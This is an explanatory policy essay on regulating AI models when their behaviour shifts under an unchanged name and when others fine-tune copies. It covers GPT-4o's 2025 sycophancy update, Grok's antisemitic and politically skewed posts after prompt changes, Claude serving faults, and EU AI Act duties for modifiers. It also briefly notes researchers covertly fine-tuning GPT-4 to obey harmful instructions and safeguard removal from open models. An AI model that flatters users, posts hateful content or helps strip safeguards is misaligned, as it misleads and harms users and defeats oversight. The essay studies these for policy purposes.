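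A model spec is a developer's document setting out how its models should behave, for example when they should refuse a request. In *A post-training approach to AI regulation with Model Specs* (2024), the post-training researcher Nathan Lambert proposed that regulators could start by requiring developers to publish one. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest how to write such a duty without defining what counts as a new model. The developer could draw the boundaries between its models wherever it liked, as long as an up-to-date published spec covered each model or system it offered to the public. One spec could cover a whole product line, and an update would need a new spec only if the intended behaviour changed.

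Requiring developers to publish rules for their models' behaviour would help in cases like April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o flatter users for a few days. If a developer has published a rule against flattery, users can tell that such an update is a fault and not a policy, even if they don't know which version they are using. If the developer intended the behaviour, critics would have a written policy to object to.

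A spec describes only what the developer wants, however, so someone still has to test a particular version to find out whether it complies. The law would also have to make developers date their specs and keep old editions, or a company could rewrite its spec after an incident to match what the model had done. A duty limited to publicly available models would not have covered the unreleased system that took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

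## How much behaviour changes under an unchanged name

One file per model family is enough only if later versions behave much like the version the regulator first studied. Providers keep changing the weights, instructions and serving software of models already in use, and OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic have each published accounts of changes that went wrong. These accounts show how much behaviour can change under the same name, but they are a poor guide to how often it does, because companies rarely write post-mortems of updates that went well. Researchers' repeated tests of the same services or product lines are better evidence of frequency.

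### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

The April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter its users changed the model's weights, which was not unusual. By early May, OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o in the year since its launch, each using new post-training to change the model's personality and helpfulness.

The scores that guide reinforcement learning combine several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and consistent with OpenAI's model spec. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. It also made changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement).

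The update generally scored well on OpenAI's standard test sets, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' doubts and later called this the wrong decision.

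The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In less than a week, the name "GPT-4o" had referred to the old weights, the new weights, the new weights with a different prompt, and the old weights again. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

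This update would probably not have triggered a family-level duty. OpenAI expected it to be fairly subtle and did not announce it in advance, so the company would have had little reason to revise a model report under the EU's Code of Practice. OpenAI later concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch", which is a difficulty for any rule that relies on the provider to identify large launches beforehand.

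A duty attached to exact versions would have given the update its own identifier. But OpenAI had tested this version and approved it, so the duty would have stopped the release only if the required tests had included one for sycophancy. The company found the fault by monitoring the live service for two days, and a duty to monitor attaches most naturally to the deployed system.

### xAI's changes to Grok's instructions

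Changing a system prompt can take minutes and doesn't require retraining the model. Grok, xAI's chatbot, answers users publicly on the social network X, so the effects of a new prompt are easy to see. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, describes several changes to Grok's prompt.

In February 2025, users found that Grok had instructions to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI engineer blamed an employee and said the company had reversed the change as soon as users pointed it out. Early on 14 May (The Decoder, 2025), someone changed the prompt again, and Grok began to mention "white genocide" in South Africa when asked about baseball and taxes. xAI called the change unauthorised. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, whoever made it had bypassed the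 company's review process. xAI promised to publish its prompts, tighten its checks and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

Over the weekend of 4 July, xAI changed its published prompt to instruct Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims. On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic comments.

Czopek links these posts to the weekend's changes, but xAI (2025) gave a different explanation. A code update late on 7 July had accidentally added an old set of instructions, which were active for 16 hours before the company disabled the bot. Its engineers experimented with the instructions and found that the lines responsible told Grok not to fear offending people, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human. As a result, Grok tended to join in when a thread contained hate speech. This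 explanation comes from xAI alone. If it is right, publishing the prompt was not enough to reveal the harmful lines, because they arrived through separate code.

The New York Times tried to measure the effect of xAI's published system prompts by putting 41 political questions to Grok through its API with the prompts xAI had used at different dates, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to judge with the 16 May prompt, but with the 6 July prompt it answered that data suggested the left had been associated with more violent incidents.

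According to the Times's summary in FlowingData (2025), by 11 July answers to more than half of the 41 questions had moved to the right and about a third had moved to the left, so few can have stayed the same. A version of Grok for businesses, which runs without these instructions, gave more neutral answers. The experiment is good evidence about prompts because the reporters chose the prompts, but it only roughly reproduces the public bot. xAI also replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4 on 9 July.

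Duties attached to the model family or to the weights would not have covered the February, May and July incidents. xAI described the July fault as independent of the language model and wrote that the fault had affected no other service. A configuration identifier would have changed on 14 May and 7 July if it covered the final instructions the model received. Investigators could have used those changes to identify which dates to examine, but the identifier would not have prevented the posts on X.

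A system-level duty to test the whole bot after every change might have helped in July. xAI described testing the whole bot when it connects a new model, but the July update involved no new model. The May incident required a different remedy, because somebody evaded the existing review process. Rules about who can change a live prompt concern the company's internal controls, which a developer-level duty covers best.

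### Faults in the software that runs Claude

Behaviour can also change without the provider intending it. Anthropic runs its Claude models on three kinds of chip and sells access both directly and through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. Its report *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes faults in this infrastructure in August and September 2025. Another Anthropic report, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, describes problems with the company's programming tool, Claude Code, in the spring of 2026.

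| Change | Main dates | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer texts | 5 August to 4 September 2025 | Worse answers to 0.8% of requests at first and 16% at the peak |
| Wrong settings on one type of chip | 25 August to 2 September 2025 | Occasional Thai or Chinese characters in English answers; errors in code |
| New code exposed a fault in a compiler, which translates programs into chip instructions | Late August to 12 September 2025 | The most likely next token sometimes disappeared from consideration |
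| Claude Code's default reasoning effort cut from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | Faster answers that users found less intelligent |
| A bug repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in resumed sessions | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool |
| A new line in the system prompt limited the length of answers | 16 to 20 April 2026 | Worse code; a 3% drop on one evaluation |

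The compiler fault had an indirect cause. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the serving software then picks from the more likely ones. Parts of Anthropic's software did this arithmetic with 16-bit numbers and other parts with 32-bit numbers, so they could identify different tokens as the most likely. In December 2024 engineers added a workaround for a related bug. In August 2025 they removed it, believing they had fixed the cause, which exposed a deeper fault in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens. The same prompt could then work in one request and fail in the next.

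The effects also depended on where people used the model. At its peak, the routing fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests overall, but never more than 0.18% of those on Amazon's service and under 0.0004% of those on Google's. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong server, and their follow-up messages tended to go there too. Someone evaluating Sonnet 4 through Google's service that week would have seen almost no sign of the problem.

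Anthropic's benchmarks and safety evaluations missed the 2025 faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. User complaints led to their discovery, although the complaints were confusing because three faults with different symptoms overlapped. In 2026, Anthropic's weeks of testing the new prompt line also showed no decline. Its engineers removed lines one by one and ran a broader set of tests only after users complained, and one of those tests showed the 3% drop.

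Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had fully documented the causes, and it had explained the lower effort setting to users when it made the change. It explained the other two problems after it had fixed them.

None of these six changes involved new weights, so they would all have been missed by a family-level duty or by a version-level duty based on a hash of the weights. Choosing a fixed snapshot did not protect customers in 2025, since Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) lists the API among the affected services. Even the five-part identifier for the imaginary service Helper would have missed the 2025 faults unless its "settings" included the serving software. In 2026 the API worked normally, so testing the models through it would not have detected the worse results that Claude Code users were getting.

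A system-level duty would cover these cases if it required continuous checks on the live product. Anthropic now plans such checks, and also plans to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's prompt. Whether the law should require these measures depends on its purpose. Anthropic described garbled text and poor code, not dangerous answers. A regulator concerned only with catastrophic risk could reasonably leave such faults to the company and its customers, but a hospital that relies on the model would have to take them more seriously.

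The configuration behind a fixed model name seems to change routinely. OpenAI attaches a short code to its API responses to mark the configuration that produced them. Ristea and Mavroudis analysed 69,600 observations of this code for six model names over two months and found that no name, not even a dated snapshot, was stable enough to identify one configuration. But a new code doesn't show that answers became worse, or even changed noticeably.

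### What changed in GPT-4 in 2023

Researchers already disagreed in 2023 about whether a change in behaviour reflects a change in ability. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on eight tasks.

One task was to decide whether a number was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. Another was to count the "happy" numbers in an interval, which are numbers that eventually reach 1 when repeatedly replaced with the sum of their squared digits. For example, 13 is happy because 1² + 3² = 10 and 1² + 0² = 1. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 30.6% to 48.2%.

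Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, objected that the study had measured the models' behaviour rather than their ability. TechTalks' *The truth about ChatGPT's degrading capabilities* (2023) explains that the first version of the test contained only prime numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor found that the March model nearly always guessed "prime" and the June model nearly always guessed "composite". When they tested the models on 500 composite numbers, the decline disappeared.

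Chen and colleagues' later test used 500 primes and 500 composites, and the fall from 84.0% to 51.1% comes from that balanced set. The June model still called almost every number composite, which would score about 50% without any mathematics. But the March model classified most numbers of both kinds correctly, so it was doing more than guessing. The instructions explain much of the difference:

| How the testers asked GPT-4 | March | June | Fall |
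|---|---|---|---|
| With an instruction to reason step by step | 84.0% | 51.1% | 32.9 points |
| For the answer only | 59.6% | 51.0% | 8.6 points |

About three-quarters of the decline disappears when the testers leave out the instruction. In March GPT-4 followed the instruction and wrote 638 characters on average. In June the model usually ignored it and wrote about four, enough for only a yes or no. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the model still largely had the ability. In a later summary, they added that users needed slightly different prompts to get the model to use it.

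The distinction between habit and ability partly supports the family view. A regulator's finding that a family can explain how to make a dangerous chemical should remain useful through many updates, but a finding that the model refuses to explain it is much less durable. *ChatGPT Ain't What It Used to Be* reports that, in Chen and colleagues' tests on sensitive questions, GPT-4's rate of direct answers fell to 5% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 2% to 8%. A duty to repeat the tests on each version would have caught both shifts, and customers could have avoided them for a time by staying with the March snapshots.

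*ChatLog* (2023), which recorded ChatGPT's answers to the same tests over several months, found generally smaller changes. Chen and colleagues describe most of them as under 5%. Exceptions included a reading test on which the score fell from 58.07% in March to 48.20% in April. On a test of recognising emotions, the score rose from 24.90% to 28.88% between June and July and was back at 25.10% by September. The clearest changes came between March and April and between June and July, with a stable period in between. This pattern suggests that the model was updated occasionally rather than changing every day.

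### Refusals from one release to the next

Later studies measured safety behaviour more directly, though mostly across models with new version numbers. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared eight releases in two phases, scoring their responses for harmfulness. The newer GPT and Claude models refused substantially less often than their predecessors. Mistral's newer Pixtral model refused slightly less often, and Alibaba's newer Qwen model refused slightly more often.

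Fewer refusals can mean that a model has stopped rejecting harmless requests or started helping with harmful ones. The study's scale put refusals in the least harmful category, so a model that refused everything would look perfectly safe. The results therefore don't show that the newer GPT and Claude models were more dangerous. But a regulator who tested only the earlier release, rather than each version, would have overestimated how often its successor refused.

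The best evidence for the family view comes from *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), a large audit that found refusal and compliance varied less within model families than between them. One test used ToxiGen, a collection of hateful and harmless statements about demographic groups. From Meta's Llama-2-7B to Llama-3.1-8B, the rate of needless refusals rose only from 6.62% to 8.61%, and the rate of unsafe responses stayed below 0.12%. The study concludes that one snapshot appears "reasonably representative" of the models that share its post-training lineage.

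The two studies are compatible, because GPT's refusal rate can fall substantially and still remain closer to an earlier GPT's than to another company's. Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 came from separate pre-training runs, so they are different models under the European Commission's guidelines, and their similarity gives less support to the EU's definition of a model than it first appears to. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* attributes that similarity mainly to the developer's aims in post-training. If that is right, a regulator who wants to predict refusals should group models by who post-trained them and for what purpose, which is closer to grouping by product line or developer than by training run. The similarity also lasts only as long as the developer keeps the same aims, and OpenAI changed its aims by adding one new reward signal.

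### Differences that may be test noise

Users sometimes report changes that never happened. In April 2024, users complained that Claude 3 had become worse since its launch. Anthropic's Jason Clinton replied that the model file was exactly the same as at launch, that every server ran the same software, and that the company had not changed the temperature, which controls randomness (quoted in Willison, 2024). Outsiders could not check this. But users can notice more faults in a model the longer they use it, so complaints alone are weak evidence of an update.

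Formal tests have a similar problem. Suppose evaluators put n separate requests to each of two versions and measure refusal rates p₁ and p₂. The usual margin for the difference is about

1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

If the true rates are equal, chance produces a difference larger than the margin of error in only about one in twenty comparisons. The two imaginary audits of Helper measured 98% on Monday and 90% on Friday. With 50 requests each, the margin is about 9.2 percentage points, so the 8-point gap could easily be chance. With 100 each, the margin is about 6.5 points, smaller than the gap, so a real change becomes more likely.

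Detecting a small change takes a much larger test. If a coding score fell from 80% to 77%, evaluators would need about 1,440 tasks for each version before the difference reached the margin of error. They could use fewer tasks if they gave both versions the same ones and compared the results task by task.

Repeating a test can also change the result even when the model stays the same. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a safety test for AI agents that use tools, measures the share of attack scenarios in which a model fails at least once. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed in 3% of scenarios after one run and 11% after ten. The older GPT-4o rose from 23% to 51%. An evaluator who ran an old version once and a new one ten times could report a large decline in safety even if both versions behaved the same.

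*The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) changed only the date in a system prompt and found that some jailbreaks succeeded more often on some plausible dates than on others. Part of this difference may come from the choice of prompts, since the researchers used jailbreaks that had already succeeded under one particular date. On harmless prompts, which they had not selected this way, no plausible date significantly changed how often any model refused. If a provider inserts today's date into its system prompt, its configuration hash will change every day, so it should hash the prompt's template and log the date separately. Evaluators comparing two versions should give both the same date.

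## Who answers for fine-tuned copies made by others

OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic could reverse their faulty updates because they ran the services themselves. A developer that publishes its weights can't do this for copies that other companies download and train further. A company that makes a fine-tuned copy may keep most of the original's name while knowing little about how the developer trained or tested it. Legislators have to decide whether the original developer or the company that modified the model answers for the copy.

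### The one-third rule

A recital of the AI Act acknowledges that a company can turn a general-purpose model into a new one by modifying it, but the Act doesn't specify when that company becomes the new model's provider. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a downstream modifier becomes a provider only if its work significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. To make this easier to apply, the Commission adds an indicative criterion:

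computation used for the modification > ⅓ × computation used to train the original

For an original model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold is 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is 20,000 times the compute of a company that fine-tunes the model with 10²¹ FLOP. Suppose the model uses 200 billion parameters for each token. At six operations per parameter per token, 10²¹ FLOP is enough for about 830 million tokens of extra training. Reaching the threshold would take nearly 17 trillion tokens, more than DeepSeek used to pre-train V3.

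The Commission reasons that a modification on this scale will use a lot of new data and change the model in ways that regulators and customers need to know about. It also thinks the original provider could not reasonably foresee the effect on systemic risk. The threshold is relative because training a larger model on the same data takes proportionally more computation, so a fixed threshold would be easier to cross with a large model than with a small one.

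The draft guidelines of April 2025 set a fixed threshold of about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines*. DeepSeek used roughly 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP to train V3.1 on an additional 839 billion tokens. Another company doing the same work would have used about 60 times the draft threshold, but only 6% of V3's original computation.

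DeepSeek itself could use any amount of computation without creating a new model, because the Commission treats all of a provider's later work on a model as part of the same model. According to Hacker and Holweg's *The regulation of fine-tuning*, the draft would have applied a one-third line to the original provider too. In the final version, whether a training run creates a new model can depend on who carries it out. This is a sensible way to assign responsibility, since the original provider already has duties for the model and an outsider does not. It is less useful for deciding whether an earlier safety test still applies.

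If a modifier cannot be expected to know or estimate how much computation the original model took to train, the guidelines instead use a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for other general-purpose models.

| Original model | Line if the modifier can find or estimate the original's computation | Line if it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| The example above, with systemic risk, at 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
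| DeepSeek-V3, at about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²² |

The fallback is six times stricter in the first case and 33 times stricter in the second, so a company planning a large modification has good reason to find an estimate.

The Commission admits that few modifications currently meet the criterion and calls it primarily forward-looking. Post-training could change this. Hacker and Holweg cite an estimate that post-training used 40% of the computation for OpenAI's o1. A company that did that much post-training on someone else's base model would use two-thirds as much computation as the base model took, twice the one-third threshold.

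### Duties on either side of the line

A modifier that becomes a provider must document its changes for the AI Office and for companies that build on the model. Its copyright policy and public summary of training data only need to cover the data it added. If it is based outside the EU, it must also appoint a representative there. Releasing the model under a free and open-source licence can remove the documentation and representative duties, but the modifier still needs the copyright policy and the training data summary.

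The modifier's duties are much heavier when the original model has systemic risk, because the Commission presumes that the modified model has it too. The modifier must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

Most modifiers will have none of these duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances". But they can still have duties for the product they build, for example if they turn a chatbot into a hiring tool. The EU's ban on systems that make non-consensual intimate images has no compute threshold either. It covers companies that use a system for this purpose as well as those that sell one, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

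Below the one-third line, it is unclear who has to update the model's documentation. In *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), Orrick reads the guidelines as implying that the original provider remains responsible, even for changes it did not make. But the Act doesn't require the modifier to tell the provider about them. Orrick advises providers to require notice by contract, along with audit rights and compensation if the modifier's breach leads to a fine. This could work for a commercial licence, but the developer of an open model has less freedom. If its licence restricts modification too much, the licence no longer counts as free and open-source, and the developer loses its exemptions. The Commission allows proportionate terms that restrict dangerous uses.

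The guidelines also leave open whether repeated changes add up. If a company modifies a model four times, using 10% of the original computation each time, no single change passes the line but the total does. Orrick advises modifiers to keep a running count, but this would not help if four companies each made one of the changes, building on one another's work. The draft guidelines partly addressed the problem. A modifier of a model below 10²⁵ FLOP could become a provider if its work took the combined total past that threshold. The final section on modifiers omits this provision.

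Even the name a company gives a model might affect whether it counts as the model's provider. Hacker and Holweg argue that a company offering its staff a version of GPT-4 as "PromptCompany-GPT" should count as the provider, because it lends the model its own reputation, but that it would avoid this by choosing a made-up name such as "UnicornGPT". *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025) describes an IT company that sells a GPT-4 chatbot platform under a new name, with its own prompts and document retrieval. The company concluded that it was not a model provider, because its changes did not significantly alter the model's risk. On Hacker and Holweg's reading, its status could depend on whether the new name suggested that it had helped to develop the model.

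### Fine-tuning through an API

A company can also have a model fine-tuned without having its weights. It uploads examples to the developer's service, and the developer's computers train and host the new version. The company chooses the data, but the developer has the new weights and can delete them.

A European Commission footnote leaves who counts as the modifier to case-by-case assessment, in which control over the weights may be an important factor. If the developer counts as the modifier because it controls the weights, the customer's fine-tune is another version of the developer's existing model, and the one-third rule doesn't apply. A later AI Office document also refers to operational control over the resulting system, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

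There is a practical case for making the developer responsible here, since it can inspect the training data, test the result and withdraw access, while the customer may be unable to add its own safeguards. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) suggests that a modifier with access to the weights may be better placed to find and reduce risks than one working through an API.

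But the developer's checks can fail. Williams and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers covertly fine-tuned GPT-4 through OpenAI's API to act on harmful instructions, despite inspection of the training data and filters on inputs and outputs. A developer also can't know how every customer intends to use its models. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, was used by more than 1,000 organisations in early 2023 and more than 18,000 by the year's end. A customer that deliberately hides what it is doing should answer for the result, whoever holds the weights.

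### Whether small fine-tunes change safety

The one-third rule works well only if small amounts of training usually leave a model's risks largely unchanged. Several studies have tested this by comparing fine-tuned models with the originals.

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that Meta's Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral's Mistral-7B-v0.3 became less safe, and their results less consistent across repeated evaluations, after fine-tuning on ordinary instructions and answers. The researchers used 14,624 pairs from each of two widely used collections, in editions without safety-related questions, to separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of any safety training. Even at 500 tokens a pair, one pass through either set is only about 7 million tokens, whereas pre-training typically uses trillions.

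Specialist models give a more mixed picture. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, puts models through conversations of three turns that try to draw out unsafe answers. It compares two medical models with the Qwen3 models from which their developers made them:

| Size | Safety score of the Qwen3 original | Safety score of the medical fine-tune | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 5.60 | 4.50 | 1.10 |
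| 32 billion parameters | 6.40 | 4.85 | 1.55 |

The originals and fine-tunes are the same size, so size can't explain the difference. The larger model also lost more, which is a reason not to assume that a more capable base model will be safer after fine-tuning.

*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tests more medical models as controllers for a care robot. UltraMedical was consistently safer than its base models, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe than theirs. The effect of fine-tuning on Google's MedGemma depended on the model's size. Overall, medical fine-tuning had no significant safety benefit. The study's explanation is that training on clinical questions rewards a model for doing as it is asked, which may weaken its tendency to refuse. UltraMedical's results suggest that developers can avoid this if they plan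 for it.

These tests mostly measure refusals, so a worse score doesn't mean the model has learned anything dangerous. But a hospital can't assume that the original model's safety results apply to the specialist version it has bought.

Some modifiers remove safeguards on purpose. Williams and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 that found this could be done to openly released models at relatively low cost, leaving their capabilities largely intact. The studies show that a change far below the one-third threshold can matter greatly for safety. They used older models, so they don't establish how well the safeguards in current open models would resist removal.

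Small modifications can also add abilities. Williams and colleagues cite research by Davidson and others on improvements made after training that take little computation, such as teaching a model to use a web browser. Most of the improvements studied raised benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have. Fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the computation used in the original training, and 1% is about a thirtieth of the Commission's indicative threshold. A company could therefore meet the underlying test of a "significant change" while staying far below that threshold. The guidelines allow the Commission to treat such a company as a provider, but they don't explain how the Commission would identify one.

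So far, there is much less evidence of harm outside the laboratory. Williams and colleagues found verifiable examples of modifiers causing concrete harm "surprisingly scarce", perhaps because it is hard to prove that a modification caused the harm. News reports about a deepfake, for instance, rarely establish whether its maker used a modified model.

### How many copies there are, and where they came from

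Hugging Face reportedly hosted more than 900,000 models by early 2025, and Williams and colleagues thought many of them were modified versions of others. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) surveyed the site's small text-generation models, those with one to two billion parameters, and found about 2,700 tagged as derivatives of just four: Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-1B, Qwen3-1.7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B.

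The researchers used keywords to reduce the 2,700 models to about 1,300. They then had a language model read each one's README, the page on which its maker describes it, and answer yes or no to whether the page documented the model's task, training method, dataset and safety. They reviewed the best-scoring pages by hand and usually chose three or four derivatives of each base model for safety testing. These included coding and cybersecurity models, and some models that had been trained on harmful data or modified to remove refusals. Because the selection favours well-documented models, it can't show how good the average README is.

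None of the four questions concerned a model's ancestry. The count relies on tags, so it misses untagged derivatives. A tag that names the base model also doesn't identify which revision the modifier downloaded, so an investigator would need a hash to tell whether a derivative came from a faulty revision.

A model can also derive from more than one other model. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B by training a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family on answers written by R1. A company that fine-tunes it inherits Qwen's weights and some of R1's behaviour. A recall of R1 for flawed reasoning might need to cover this model, although it contains none of R1's weights. Hacker and Holweg would generally treat a distilled model as entirely new, which makes its maker fully responsible but does not remove the need to record where its training examples came from.

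### Regulating the modifier or the original developer

Williams and colleagues consider three ways governments could deal with these risks, and think a combination may work best. They use "downstream developer" for anyone who changes another company's model by fine-tuning it or adding software around it.

A government could regulate modifiers directly by requiring them to register, update the original documentation, test the modified model, restore any safeguards they had weakened, or report incidents. The regulator could then act against the company that made a risky change, and well-meaning companies would know what to do. Williams and colleagues would ideally limit these duties to modifiers who have raised a risk to an unacceptable level, or are likely to, and only where regulating them as well as the original developer would meaningfully reduce that risk. One possible criterion is whether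 the original developer's safety case (a structured argument that the model is safe enough) still holds after the modification.

The second option is to make the original developer prepare for other people's changes. The developer could test what happens when someone fine-tunes the model, allow a wider safety margin, vet customers, or prohibit certain modifications in its licence. Another proposal would bar fine-tuning above a set amount, such as 10% of the original computation, unless the developer carries out extra checks, but this cap would miss most of the changes described above. The developer also can't monitor or withdraw weights already downloaded, so for open models it has to take most precautions before release. If the law made developers answer for every later modification, some would probably stop publishing weights.

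Governments could instead issue voluntary guidance and clarify how existing liability law applies to anyone who modifies a model. This would spare small companies new paperwork, but liability law mostly takes effect after someone has been harmed.

Williams and colleagues recommend voluntary guidance for both original developers and modifiers. They also want any rules for original developers to address later modifications, and they want governments to be ready to regulate some modifiers if those measures prove inadequate. This order makes sense for hosted models, because their developers can still intervene. The developer's precautions are less dependable for open models, so the case for placing some duty on modifiers is stronger.

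The main argument against such duties is that they would affect so many people. If each of the 2,700 derivatives in the Hugging Face survey needed one person-week of official review, the European Union's 36-person evaluation unit would spend 75 weeks on copies of four very small models. Many modifiers are students, researchers or start-ups. Williams and colleagues warn that compliance costs fall disproportionately on small companies and could leave the market to large ones. There may also be too few experts to prepare good safety cases for everyone, and modifiers may lack the necessary information about the original model.

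People who remove safeguards to do harm are unlikely to register. A filing duty would mostly reach companies like the makers of medical models, who may have weakened safety by accident. The duty would still be useful, because these companies sell to hospitals and would probably fix the problem if they knew. They could find out by running the original model's safety tests on both the original and their own version, which takes far less work than a full safety case.

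### Scaling duties with the modification

Hacker and Holweg propose that duties should increase with the extent of a modification and with the likelihood and severity of the harm it could cause. They would keep the one-third threshold but add "consequence scanning", a structured check for major new risks. A modifier would normally become a provider if the modification exceeded that threshold or the scan found such a risk.

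Under this test, a company that fine-tunes a model on well-chosen industrial data would usually remain outside the rules. A company that trains a model on hate speech would become a provider however little computation it used, as would a company that alters the weights to disable refusals. The test also covers changes that involve no training. Connecting a model to the files of a nuclear oversight agency could matter, though connecting it to an ordinary company archive normally would not.

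This fits the evidence on small fine-tunes better than computation alone, but it requires the modifier to predict how its data will change the model. The instruction collections that made Llama and Mistral less safe contained no safety-related questions, so a company reviewing them might have found nothing to worry about. Hacker and Holweg recognise that even minimal fine-tuning can change behaviour unexpectedly. They recommend that the original provider test the base model and that the modifier test its own version in the setting where people will use it. For small modifiers, testing their own version matters more than the scan.

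Their test would also be less predictable than the Commission's, because two lawyers could disagree about whether a scan reveals a "major" risk, whereas a company can calculate whether it has used a third of the original computation. Hacker and Holweg would simplify compliance for smaller companies without reducing their liability. Endal and colleagues, who advise or work for companies that build on AI models, consider the existing documentation duties manageable for models without systemic risk, since companies need most of the records for other purposes. The IT company with the GPT-4 platform decided to keep technical documentation although it thought the law did not require it.

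Hacker and Holweg also propose a public database of general-purpose models and their modifications. The database would fill many of the gaps in Hugging Face's tags if each entry included the exact base version and a short account of the changes. A small developer modifying a model could supply this in a few minutes, because it must choose a base version before training.

A company that modifies a model may have to pay for harm even if the AI Act does not make it a provider. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by December 2026, expressly covers software. Under the directive, a company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then makes it available counts as a manufacturer. The directive covers death, injury, damage to consumers' property and loss of their data. Claims about discrimination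 or defamation generally fall under national law instead.

Hacker and Holweg would divide liability by comparing the modified model with the original. If only the modified version produces the harmful output, the modifier would be liable. If the original also produces it in a statistically significant number of tests, the original provider would be liable. Both may be liable if the modification made an existing fault worse. The comparison requires a copy of the exact base version. Someone who modifies an open model can keep the files they downloaded, but a customer that fine-tunes through an API has to rely on the developer to keep the base version.

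## Whether outsiders can tell which version was tested and which is running

A customer who relies on a developer to keep the right version also has to trust the developer's account of which version that is. Regulators who read a safety evaluation face much the same problem when they want to know whether the service now on sale is the one the evaluators tested. They can check the developer's published records, the model's outputs, or proofs that the developer's computers produce.

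### The Silent Updates Scorecard

Abraham and Bucknall examined the published records using their Silent Updates Scorecard, which has 29 questions about version names, changelogs, differences between the chatbot and the API, the retirement of old models, links between safety evaluations and versions, reproducibility, and support for outside monitoring. They applied it to nine companies that sell access to their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. They also scored seven hosts, which run models and sell access to them, on four other questions. The hosts were AWS Bedrock, Azure OpenAI, Google Vertex AI, Together AI, Groq, Fireworks AI and Replicate.

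One person scored all the companies, using public documents and ordinary API access. A co-author then checked whether the evidence, more than 270 entries, justified each score, but did not score the companies independently, so nobody knows how often two raters would have disagreed. The pair set their scoring rules in advance and searched for counterexamples whenever no company satisfied a question. A low score means that outsiders could not find or check something, though the company may still do it internally.

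The average score was 16.4 points out of 37, and the range ran from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. Meta's API was partly closed to the public during the study, which may have lowered its score. The answers to individual questions are more informative than the totals:

| What the company offers | Companies |
|---|---|
| Version names that contain a date or version number | 9 of 9 |
| A public changelog | 8 of 9 |
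| Safety results expressed in numbers | 7 of 9 |
| Safety comparisons between one version and the next | 6 of 9 |
| Documentation of how to stay on one exact version | 5 of 9 |
| Terms of service that allow outsiders to run benchmarks | 3 of 9 |
| Changelog entries about changes relevant to safety | 2 of 9 |
| An exact version name in the safety evaluation | 1 of 9, in part |
| A way to match an API response to the evaluation of the same version | 0 of 9 |
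| The exact snapshot behind the chatbot | 0 of 7 with a comparable chatbot |

Most companies record new models and price changes in their changelogs, but they record changes in the behaviour of existing models less consistently. According to the paper's text, four companies document behaviour changes, but the score printed beside the text is three of nine.

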